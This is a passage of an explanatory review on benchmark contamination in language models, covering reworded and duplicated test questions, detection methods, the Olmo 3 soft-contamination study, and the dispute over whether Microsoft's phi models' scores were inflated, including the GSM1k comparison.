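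*DVD* (2026) proposes a detector for leaks that don't lead to full recitation. It also collects several answers at a raised temperature, but looks for variation among them. On a leaked problem, some answers should follow the memorised solution while others depart from it. The probabilities of the least likely tokens should therefore vary more from answer to answer than on a clean problem. This fits the description of brittle memorisation, in which recall works only some of the time.

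### Further training can lower the score

Training on more fresh web text weakened the effect of the leak, as it did in the multiple-choice experiments. Weight decay cannot have contributed here because the researchers had switched it off.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on MATH's training split, which raised the test scores of models with little contamination and lowered those of heavily contaminated ones. The lightly contaminated models had few memorised solutions to lose and could benefit from practice with the format and the subject. Fine-tuning probably hurt the heavily contaminated models by overwriting some of the exact token sequences they depended on.

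These models' test scores probably fell after fine-tuning because the models had lost memorised solutions. Developers usually take such a fall as a sign of lost ability, but the results on the reworded problems showed that these models had almost no mathematical ability to lose. For a stronger model, a developer could tell which had happened by scoring original and reworded problems before and after fine-tuning. Lost memorisation should lower mainly the score on the originals, while lost ability should lower both scores.

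Kocyigit and Yildirim found that fine-tuning restored the advantage of their contaminated models, which seems to contradict Schaeffer's result. But those models had seen only five copies of each test. Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared contaminated models with clean ones after the same fine-tuning, whereas the fall in Schaeffer's experiment is a change in one model's own score. A contaminated model can lose points in fine-tuning and still finish ahead of a clean one.

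### Beyond 344 million parameters

Even the largest model in the experiment is small for a small language model, and all the results come from one benchmark, one type of web text and one model design. A model with billions of parameters can solve some MATH problems without leaked solutions. It might combine a partly memorized solution with its own reasoning, and so could benefit from far fewer copies than a model that has to reproduce the whole solution from memory. The experiment cannot test this because its clean models could solve almost none of the problems.

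Wu and colleagues' tests of released models show that recall of leaked mathematics does occur at a larger scale. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording of 39.2% exactly, and its output contained the right final answer for 41.2%. Llama3.1-8B completed 0.6%. Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding, the setting in which recall works best.

They also showed that such a test needs new problems for comparison, because a model can sometimes guess the ending of a problem it has never seen. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B completed 10.0%, although neither model could have trained on them. Cooper and colleagues measured the same effect on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B. The model reproduced 7.54% of 10-token passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from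 outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent recall was ordinary prediction.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect harder benchmarks, such as AIME, to need a larger dose for the same gain, but they have not tested this. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did complete a smaller share of AIME 2024 problems than of MATH-500 problems. The AIME problems may be harder to memorise, or they may just have been newer and less widespread on the web.

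## Gains from reworded and equivalent questions

A model can gain from a training item that asks the same thing as a test question in different words, although it can recite a memorised solution only if it has seen the wording. Developers often leave such items in their data because they search only for shared wording.

The usual filter cuts each test question into overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams, and discards any training document that contains one of them. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that both rules miss. A GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". In both, Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four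 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The two versions share no sequence longer than four words.

A filter that matches shorter sequences catches more rewordings, but it also flags unrelated questions. For example, two MMLU algebra questions can share the same options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on) but be about different theorems.

### A 13-billion-parameter model on a par with GPT-4

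Yang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on questions that pass the filter. They had a strong language model reword each test question until the filter no longer found a match. For HumanEval, they changed the style, names and implementation of the programs. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama on the reworded tests and scored the models on the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

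| Benchmark | Model | Before | Trained on reworded test | Trained on test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 | 100 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, and Yang and colleagues describe the 13-billion-parameter models as on par with it on all three benchmarks. In their blog post *Catch me if you can!*, they jokingly announce "Llama-rephraser", a 13B model with GPT-4's performance, and say that they followed OpenAI's decontamination method and found no evidence of contamination.

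Training on translated test data also raised scores. Llama 2 13B reached 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version of the questions and options. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 48.2% on HumanEval after training on solutions translated into C, and to 67.1% with solutions in five programming languages.

Like Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this one shows what a developer could achieve by cheating. The models trained on the whole test just before the evaluation, with 16 passes for MMLU.

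In other experiments, models benefited much less when the wording changed. Rewording the MATH problems eliminated the gain for Schaeffer and colleagues' models, and changing the format did the same for the Hubble models on WinoGrande. Those models had learned from leaks during pretraining, and Schaeffer's largest had only 344 million parameters. A fully pretrained model with 7 or 13 billion parameters presumably already treats paraphrases as nearly equivalent, so an answer learned for one wording carries over to another. If so, the smallest models should gain less from reworded questions than from exact copies, but nobody has tested this across a wide range of sizes.

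The result also weakens a common check for leaks, in which evaluators reword the test and look for a drop in the score. A model trained on reworded test questions may show no drop. A drop may also have causes other than a leak. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can move performance in either direction, and that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

### What developers check

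Yang and colleagues tested methods for detecting reworded questions on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from three MMLU subjects. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reworded pairs it finds with the share of the pairs it flags that are in fact reworded. A filter that looks for shared 10-word sequences scored 0 on every reworded set.

Yang and colleagues also tried embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English rewordings but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A threshold for "similar" is also hard to choose, because different questions on one subject may have similar embeddings. They therefore used embeddings only to collect candidate pairs and had GPT-4 judge each one. This method scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

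Many developers still check for contamination by looking for shared wording, even in data that language models have written or reworded. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) calls contamination of its rephrased web text negligible because, in the worst case, only 0.057% of documents shared a 10-word sequence with a test. *CHIMERA* (2026) cites near-zero overlap as a sign that its gains on two difficult benchmarks are unlikely to come from contamination. Low overlap is weak evidence, since Yang's reworded tests would also have shown almost none. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, is more careful and acknowledges that paraphrased leaks could remain even though its filter removed 579 generated books.

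Some developers use more checks for leaked test questions. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes searching for exact matches and shared 8-word sequences, then checking with embeddings and a language model as judge.

### Equivalent programs in real training data

Yang and colleagues also ran their detector on public datasets. They found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated. They found 26 in a sample of StarCoder-Data, a large collection of code, although they note that its makers had removed files with HumanEval's descriptions or solutions. The training split of MATH contained reworded versions of 79 test problems. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and a training problem is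 to count those divisible by 11.

To see whether such material affects scores, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two pretraining corpora for programs similar to the reference solutions of MBPP and HumanEval. They measured similarity by the number of character edits needed to turn one program into the other, and with a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and layout. In the Stack, the corpus behind the StarCoderBase models, 20.8% of MBPP's solutions had a perfect match on at least one of these measures. The Stack's makers had already filtered it for both benchmarks by matching strings.

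StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 41.6% of the MBPP problems, but only 33.8% once Riddell and colleagues removed those with a perfect match in the model's training data. It must therefore have solved about 71% of the removed problems. These might have been easier, so the researchers looked at two other model families, whose training corpus contained only 3.6% of the MBPP solutions. Those models generally did worse on the problems that StarCoderBase had seen than on the rest, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the result for MBPP. The comparison is less useful for HumanEval, because many of the same solutions were in both corpora.

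Near-copies also add to the effect of exact ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (*Mosaic Memory*, 2024) inserted invented passages of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how often they could use the model's loss to pick a training passage over a new one, where guessing would give 50%. One copy of a passage gave 59%, and ten exact copies gave 90%. When they replaced four random tokens in nine of the ten copies, the figure fell only to 87%, and with 32 tokens replaced it was still 68%. A search for exact copies can therefore underestimate a model's effective exposure to a question.

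### The search of Olmo 3's data

The most extensive study of reworded and equivalent questions is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They define soft contamination as training on semantic duplicates, and they count an item as a duplicate even if it poses a more general problem than the test question.

They examined Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all the training data. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and for all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test question, they took 100 items from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs.

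The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so a search that checked only the closest match would have found far fewer. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

Most of these duplicates differed in more than wording. In 63.2% of the Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but could be solved with the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each zero as 1 and each one as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

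Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the pairs. The best one, GPT-4's rule of 50 shared characters, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which removed some of the pairs that such filters catch, but they still describe what remains in a corpus after normal cleaning. Of the developers behind the nine model releases the researchers surveyed, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned a filter based on meaning, and they gave no details.

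The counts depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training item was the more general problem. They conclude that their figures are lower bounds. False positives matter too, because a single one is enough to count a test question as duplicated. The judge accepted none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs but 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At the MBPP rate, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for 99% of problems. However, the researchers classed 40% of the close MBPP matches as duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

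### Training on half a benchmark

A duplicate in the training data does not necessarily raise a score, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran fine-tuning experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained add-on parameters on duplicates of one half, and tested the model on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training data.

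The benchmarks were MBPP, the logic grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries from MuSR. The mysteries are long stories in which the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a tree of facts, so the researchers could write new stories from the same tree or change the facts about the innocent suspect.

Each benchmark also had a related test as a control: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one version of the duplicates for each benchmark. "Similar items" are the non-duplicates in Olmo's data with the closest embeddings.

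| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | new story, changed facts | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | similar items | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
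| ZebraLogic | similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | new wording and code | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. The model could not have recalled answers to the unseen questions, so it had learned something that helps with murder mysteries of this kind. But its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

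Comparing leaked questions with held-out ones cannot detect this kind of gain. The comparison worked for Bordt and colleagues because their leak had not affected the held-out questions. Here the two halves ended almost level, so the same comparison would suggest no inflation, although the score had risen by 20 points.

The evidence that the gain is shallow is limited. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on the control test TrueDetective before the training, and guessing would give about 24%, so its score might not have risen even if its reasoning had become somewhat better. ARC-Challenge is a poor match for ZebraLogic because its questions are about science. HumanEval is the control most similar to its benchmark, MBPP. After training on MBPP duplicates, the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the MBPP score did. That looks like a broader gain in programming ability, although the uncertainty on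 each score is almost 4 points.

The effect also varied between benchmarks. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on a version with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. The researchers suspect that these changes made the training data too different from the test. They had also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

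The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. In a shorter MuSR run, accuracy rose to about 86% with solutions from Opus 4.5 and to about 82% with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, which duplicates in a real corpus may not contain.

### Four duplicates in 10,000

In real training data, duplicates are mixed with other text. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often they occur naturally. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of items were duplicates, so roughly 0.04% of all items, or 4 in 10,000, should duplicate any given problem.

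They applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo's post-training data and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. A second version contained four exact copies of each question instead, and a third contained no MuSR material. They then fine-tuned three base models on each version for ten passes. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

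| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean | Duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean models on the unseen half. Their lead was another 3 to 6 points larger on the seen half, and only this extra gain is specific to the duplicated questions. Qwen models trained on exact copies recalled the seen half almost perfectly, but did no better on the unseen half than those trained on duplicates.

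The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, the contaminated and clean models were level on the unseen half. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. With two suspects, guessing gives 50%, which was also Olmo-3-7B's starting score. The model had therefore learned almost nothing lasting about these mysteries from the clean data, and much of its gain from duplicates may have come from learning to do the task at all.

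The rate of 4 in 10,000 applies to each question separately. With 125 questions, duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, and after ten passes the model had seen 40 for each question. The researchers call the estimate conservative, but it may be too high for ordinary text. Applied to all 257 problems in the MBPP test, it would mean that about 10% of the training items duplicate an MBPP problem, unless many of them match several problems. Duplicates of the murder mysteries are probably rarer than duplicates of MBPP problems, because MBPP consists of common basic exercises and few people write murder mysteries from a tree of facts.

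The experiment is a reasonable model of post-training on data full of test-like exercises. It does not show what the same duplicates would do if scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, where the effect of exact copies can fade completely. The researchers' earlier proposal on Manifund, a site where research projects seek funding, includes a test that would come closer to showing this. They would write new questions, publish half of them, wait until developers have trained on the published half, and then test the models on the private half.

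### Leakage or ordinary learning

Yang and colleagues argue that training on reworded test questions is contamination because it can greatly distort a benchmark score. Chai and colleagues go further and count training on one random half of a benchmark as contamination of the other half. On that view, the whole gain on MuSR's unseen half is inflation. A buyer who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning would expect improvement on other mysteries too, but scores on TrueDetective did not improve.

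The opposite view is that a model which solves new problems after practising similar ones has simply learned. One MBPP problem is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the duplicate in Olmo's data is a one-line function in another programming language. The duplicate also contains an error, because 4/3 gives 1 in C-like languages and the function therefore returns too small a volume. People can invent such equivalent exercises independently, as *soft contamination*, an earlier version of the study, acknowledges. Removing all such material would leave a model without the basics that programming courses teach.

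Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this objection. Developers may now try to include every common task in the training data rather than aim for models that generalise far beyond it. A user whose task is covered has little reason to care whether the model's skill is shallow. The researchers accept the objection as valid but reply that developers should say so if this is their approach, because people normally take test scores to measure performance on material kept out of training. They add that even perfect skill at filling the gaps between known examples may not carry over to something new.

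Each view is right about some items. A paraphrase of a test question has the same answer, whoever wrote it, so it is reasonable to call it leakage. A different problem that uses the same algorithm, the most common type in both benchmarks, is closer to ordinary study material. Using such problems is a form of training on the test task, which can make models hard to compare even when no test question has leaked. Some cases fall between these types, such as a GSM8K test problem Yang and colleagues found about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother. It matches a training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison in everything but the names, the numbers and the order of the facts. They leave open whether that is contamination.

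When a small model scores high, how far the gain extends matters more than what it is called. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers also report a score on a related benchmark where the model already does much better than guessing. If only the main score rises, the skill is probably narrow, even if every test question was new to the model.

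## The phi models and the check with newly written problems

The best-known dispute over whether a small model's scores overstated its ability concerned phi, a series of models from Microsoft Research. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 7 billion tokens of training text. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, solved 33.6%, and GPT-3.5 solved 47%, according to their developers. Three months later, Microsoft released phi-1.5, a general model of the same size as phi-1 that it described as comparable to models five times larger. The papers on both models attributed their performance to "textbook quality" data.

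### What went into the models

To build phi-1's training set, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for how useful they would be to someone learning to program. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to pick 6 billion tokens of code from public collections. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions.

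There is good evidence that the filtering and the textbooks helped. A model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval when it trained on unfiltered code. On filtered code it reached 17.68% in fewer than half as many steps, and adding the textbooks brought it to 20.12%. The exercises made a much larger difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 29% before the researchers fine-tuned it on the exercises and 50.6% afterwards. Like the HumanEval problems, each exercise gave the name and description of a Python function for the model to complete.

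To train phi-1.5, Li, Bubeck and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 topics in science, daily life and common sense (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). The model scored 44.4% on ARC-Challenge, against 43.4% for Llama-2-7B. On GSM8K it scored 40.2% by writing code, while Llama-2-7B scored 14.6% and Llama-65B scored 50.9%. It did worse than Llama-2-7B on MMLU, scoring 37.6% against 45.3%.

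Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on only filtered web text and code, and it scored below 3% on GSM8K. The synthetic text must therefore account for most of phi-1.5's score. But that text could have helped by teaching arithmetic well, by giving the model practice on very similar problems, or by containing the test problems.

Li and colleagues explain that Microsoft left general web crawls out of phi-1.5's training data mainly to reduce toxic output. This removed the usual source of leaked benchmark questions, but the synthetic text could still contain some. The prompts used to generate it included samples from web datasets, and a language model that has memorised a benchmark can reproduce parts of it in the textbooks it writes.

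### Removing similar exercises and retraining

To test phi-1 for leakage, Gunasekar and colleagues first searched for 13-word sequences that occurred in both HumanEval and the exercises. Four HumanEval problems had a match, and all four were false alarms. In one, a HumanEval problem and an unrelated exercise defined the frequency of an integer in the same words.

The researchers considered this search too crude, so they also compared the programs by their embeddings and by their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names or comments. They removed the exercises similar to a HumanEval problem and retrained the model, once for each of four definitions of "similar". The strictest definition removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises and the loosest removed 354,000, or 40%. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under these two definitions. StarCoder's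 score is higher here than the 33.6% above because the researchers used a version with a special prompt.

| Exercises removed | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 71 with a similar exercise | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| 42,500 | 93 without one | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| 42,500 | all 164 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 41.5 |
| 354,000 | 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
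| 354,000 | 48 without one | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| 354,000 | all 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, did not cause phi-1's high score, because the retrained model still beat StarCoder "by a large margin". Their results support a weaker conclusion. The original phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder solved 68. After the heaviest pruning, phi-1 solved 74, which cut its lead from 15 problems to 6. A lead of 6 could easily be chance on a test of this size.

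phi-1's lead also came entirely from problems that had a similar exercise. Under the strictest definition, it solved 58 of those 71 problems and StarCoder solved 41. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder 27. The problems with a similar exercise are easier in general, since StarCoder did better on them too, but phi-1's advantage there is far larger than anything on the rest of the test.

It is hard to say how much of the 5.5-point loss came from removing near-copies of test problems, because the model was also trained on 40% fewer exercises. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to remove the same number of exercises at random and retrain. The pruning also left the textbooks and the 6 billion tokens of ordinary code untouched. Some of that code came from the Stack, where Riddell and colleagues later found many MBPP solutions.

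Yang and colleagues cite the phi-1 paper as a case where developers detected subtle contamination in text written by a language model. The paper presents the same experiment as evidence that phi-1's performance was genuine. The disagreement is partly about whether exercises that resembled the test problems without copying them count as contamination.

### Fifty unusual programming problems

Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. The team had no access to the exercises or the finished model and tried to invent tasks that nobody would set as an exercise. One problem is to write a function that sorts and joins two lists, squares every second entry, and drops small values and duplicates. GPT-4 graded each solution from 0 to 10, so a nearly correct program earned partial credit.

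| Model | New problems (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 (1.3B) | 52 | 51 |
| phi-1-small (350M) | 45 | 45 |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 37 | 29 |
| StarCoder (15.5B) | 51 | 34 |
| CodeGen-Mono (16.1B) | 38 | 29 |
| Replit (2.7B) | 37 | 22 |

The paper says that phi-1 scored significantly higher than StarCoder on the new problems, as it did on HumanEval. But its lead was 17 points on HumanEval and only 1 point on the new problems. phi-1-small beat StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval but scored 6 points below it on the new problems.

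Most models scored higher on the new problems, probably because the grading gave partial credit. StarCoder gained 17 points, and an earlier version of phi-1, not yet trained on the exercises, gained 8, but the two models that had trained on the exercises gained at most 1 point. Training on the exercises therefore seems to have improved HumanEval scores more than general programming ability, although 50 problems are too few to be sure. Still, phi-1 matched a model twelve times its size on problems that could not have leaked.

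### The objections to phi-1.5

The public dispute began after the release of phi-1.5. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, posted examples on Twitter in which the model solved mathematics problems formatted as in a benchmark but failed when the formatting changed slightly. She argued that it had memorised the data instead of learning to solve the problems. Critics called on Microsoft to publish the training data so that others could check.

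Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would a real skill that the model had practised in only one format. "Textbooks Are All You Need", the phi-1 paper, had already reported that the model's performance dropped substantially when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes. phi-1.5 was a base model with no instruction fine-tuning, and small base models often depend on the format of a question. The examples were a good reason to look for a leak, but they could not prove that there was one.

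Another objection is that developers can choose a synthetic textbook's topics to match those that benchmarks cover, even if no test question has leaked. Li and colleagues write that they "carefully selected" their 20,000 topics and that making such a dataset takes "a deep understanding of knowledge gaps". If developers find those gaps by looking at benchmark results, they can prepare a model for those benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally, without showing it any of the questions. There is no evidence that Microsoft's researchers chose topics this way, but their report gives too little detail to rule it out.

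The textbooks also contained exercises with answers, which Li and colleagues suggest may be why phi-1.5 could follow simple instructions. OPT-1.3B, a Meta model of the same size, was not trained on comparable exercises, so comparing the two models' test scores partly measures how much each was trained to answer questions.

phi-1.5's predictions of ordinary text suggest that it was a specialist. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. Averaged over the parts of the Pile, phi-1.5's perplexity was 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B and 3.5 times that of Llama-2-7B. It avoided a large deficit only on text from GitHub and Stack Exchange, two sources close to its own training data. Yet on ARC-Challenge, phi-1.5 scored 44.4% and OPT-1.3B scored 23.2%.

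A model trained mostly on textbooks will naturally be worse at predicting emails and web pages, so phi-1.5's high perplexity on them is not evidence of leakage. But it does mean that phi-1.5's test scores are a weaker guide to its other abilities than the same scores would be for a model trained on general text. Phi-1.5 also did worse than a web-trained model of similar size, Falcon-RW-1B, on 120 questions that GPT-4 wrote about internet slang. Its answers had a BLEU score of 15.8, compared with 22.8 for Falcon-RW-1B.

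Microsoft published its answer in December 2023, when Abdin, Aneja and colleagues announced phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data, but said the phi-1 study had ruled this out for phi-1. They added that the best way to judge a model is to test it on concrete uses. On Microsoft's internal datasets and tasks, phi-2 beat Mistral-7B on average, and Mistral-7B beat the Llama-2 models.

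The internal tests are relevant evidence because private questions are unlikely to have leaked, but outsiders could not repeat the tests. The phi-1 study covered only programming exercises and could not rule out leaked benchmark problems in the synthetic text that Microsoft added later. The answer also did not address the choice of topics.

### How researchers built a matched test

Outsiders can test a model without seeing its training data by writing new questions that are as hard as the old ones. A model that does worse on the new questions must have had some advantage on the old ones. The score on the new questions estimates g, the clean score in the inflation formula.

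Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, and spent about $180,000 on human writers and checkers. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The writers could not use language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers then removed more so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems in the new test, GSM1k.

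The researchers used people and old models to check how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. In one check, 19 annotators saw five problems at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time; guessing would give 20%. In another, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems may be slightly easier. If so, a model's GSM8K score is inflated by more than the gap between its two scores.

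The check with old models is weaker. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were either released before GSM8K or trained only on data from before its publication, and each scored about the same on both tests. But GPT-2 XL solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

### Gaps of up to eight points

In the published version of their study, Zhang and colleagues found drops of up to 8 percentage points (an earlier version gave 13). Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. The table shows the phi models and some others. The first three columns of numbers come from the standard set-up, in which each prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training split. The last column gives the gap with another prompt, whose examples came from elsewhere. The labels 4K and 128K show how many tokens a version can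 take in at once, in thousands.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| phi-3-mini, 4K | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| phi-3-mini, 128K | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| phi-3-medium, 4K | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| phi-3-medium, 128K | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
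| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The phi and Mistral families scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k at almost every size, while GPT-4o, Mistral Large and other leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern systematic overfitting, meaning that a model is better at the test than at the skill the test is supposed to measure.

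The gap for any one model is uncertain. For a model that scores around 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points. phi-2's gap was well outside that margin with the standard prompt but within it with the other prompt. Most of the phi-3 gaps also changed with the prompt, and one turned slightly negative.

DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is a more extreme case. It scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, presumably because the scoring program did not recognise its answers in the first format. Its gap changed from −3.1 points to +6.4. The best evidence that the phi models were overfitted is that five of the six had a positive gap with both prompts. phi-1.5, the model at the centre of the dispute, had the most stable gap of all.

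### How strong phi-2 was

phi-2 still solved just over half of the new problems. Llama-2-70B, with more than 25 times as many parameters, solved 54.4%. The two models also changed places, since phi-2 was 1.4 points ahead on GSM8K and 4 points behind on GSM1k. When two models are this close, a few points of inflation are enough to decide which one appears to be better.

Abdin, Aneja and colleagues said in their announcement of phi-2 that it outperformed Llama-2-70B on "coding and math". Their table shows it well ahead in coding, 53.7 to 38.3, but behind on GSM8K, 61.1 to 64.1. It would be fairer to say that phi-2 came close to a far larger model in school mathematics, and the results on the new problems support that claim.

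phi-1.5 also did well for its size. It solved 27.4% of GSM1k, compared with 24.6% for Llama-2-13B, which has ten times as many parameters, and 11.6% for Llama-2-7B. Microsoft had described phi-3-mini, which can run on a phone, as roughly equal to GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. On GSM1k, its 4K version scored 74.8%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.0% and the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x7B 63.0%. On this kind of problem, then, most of the phi models' advantage was real.

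If leaks caused all of phi-2's gap and the model recalled every leaked answer, the inflation formula implies that about one GSM8K problem in eight leaked. The same assumptions give one in fourteen for phi-1.5. That is far less leakage than in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who deliberately trained phi-1.5 on whole tests and raised its MMLU score by more than 30 points.

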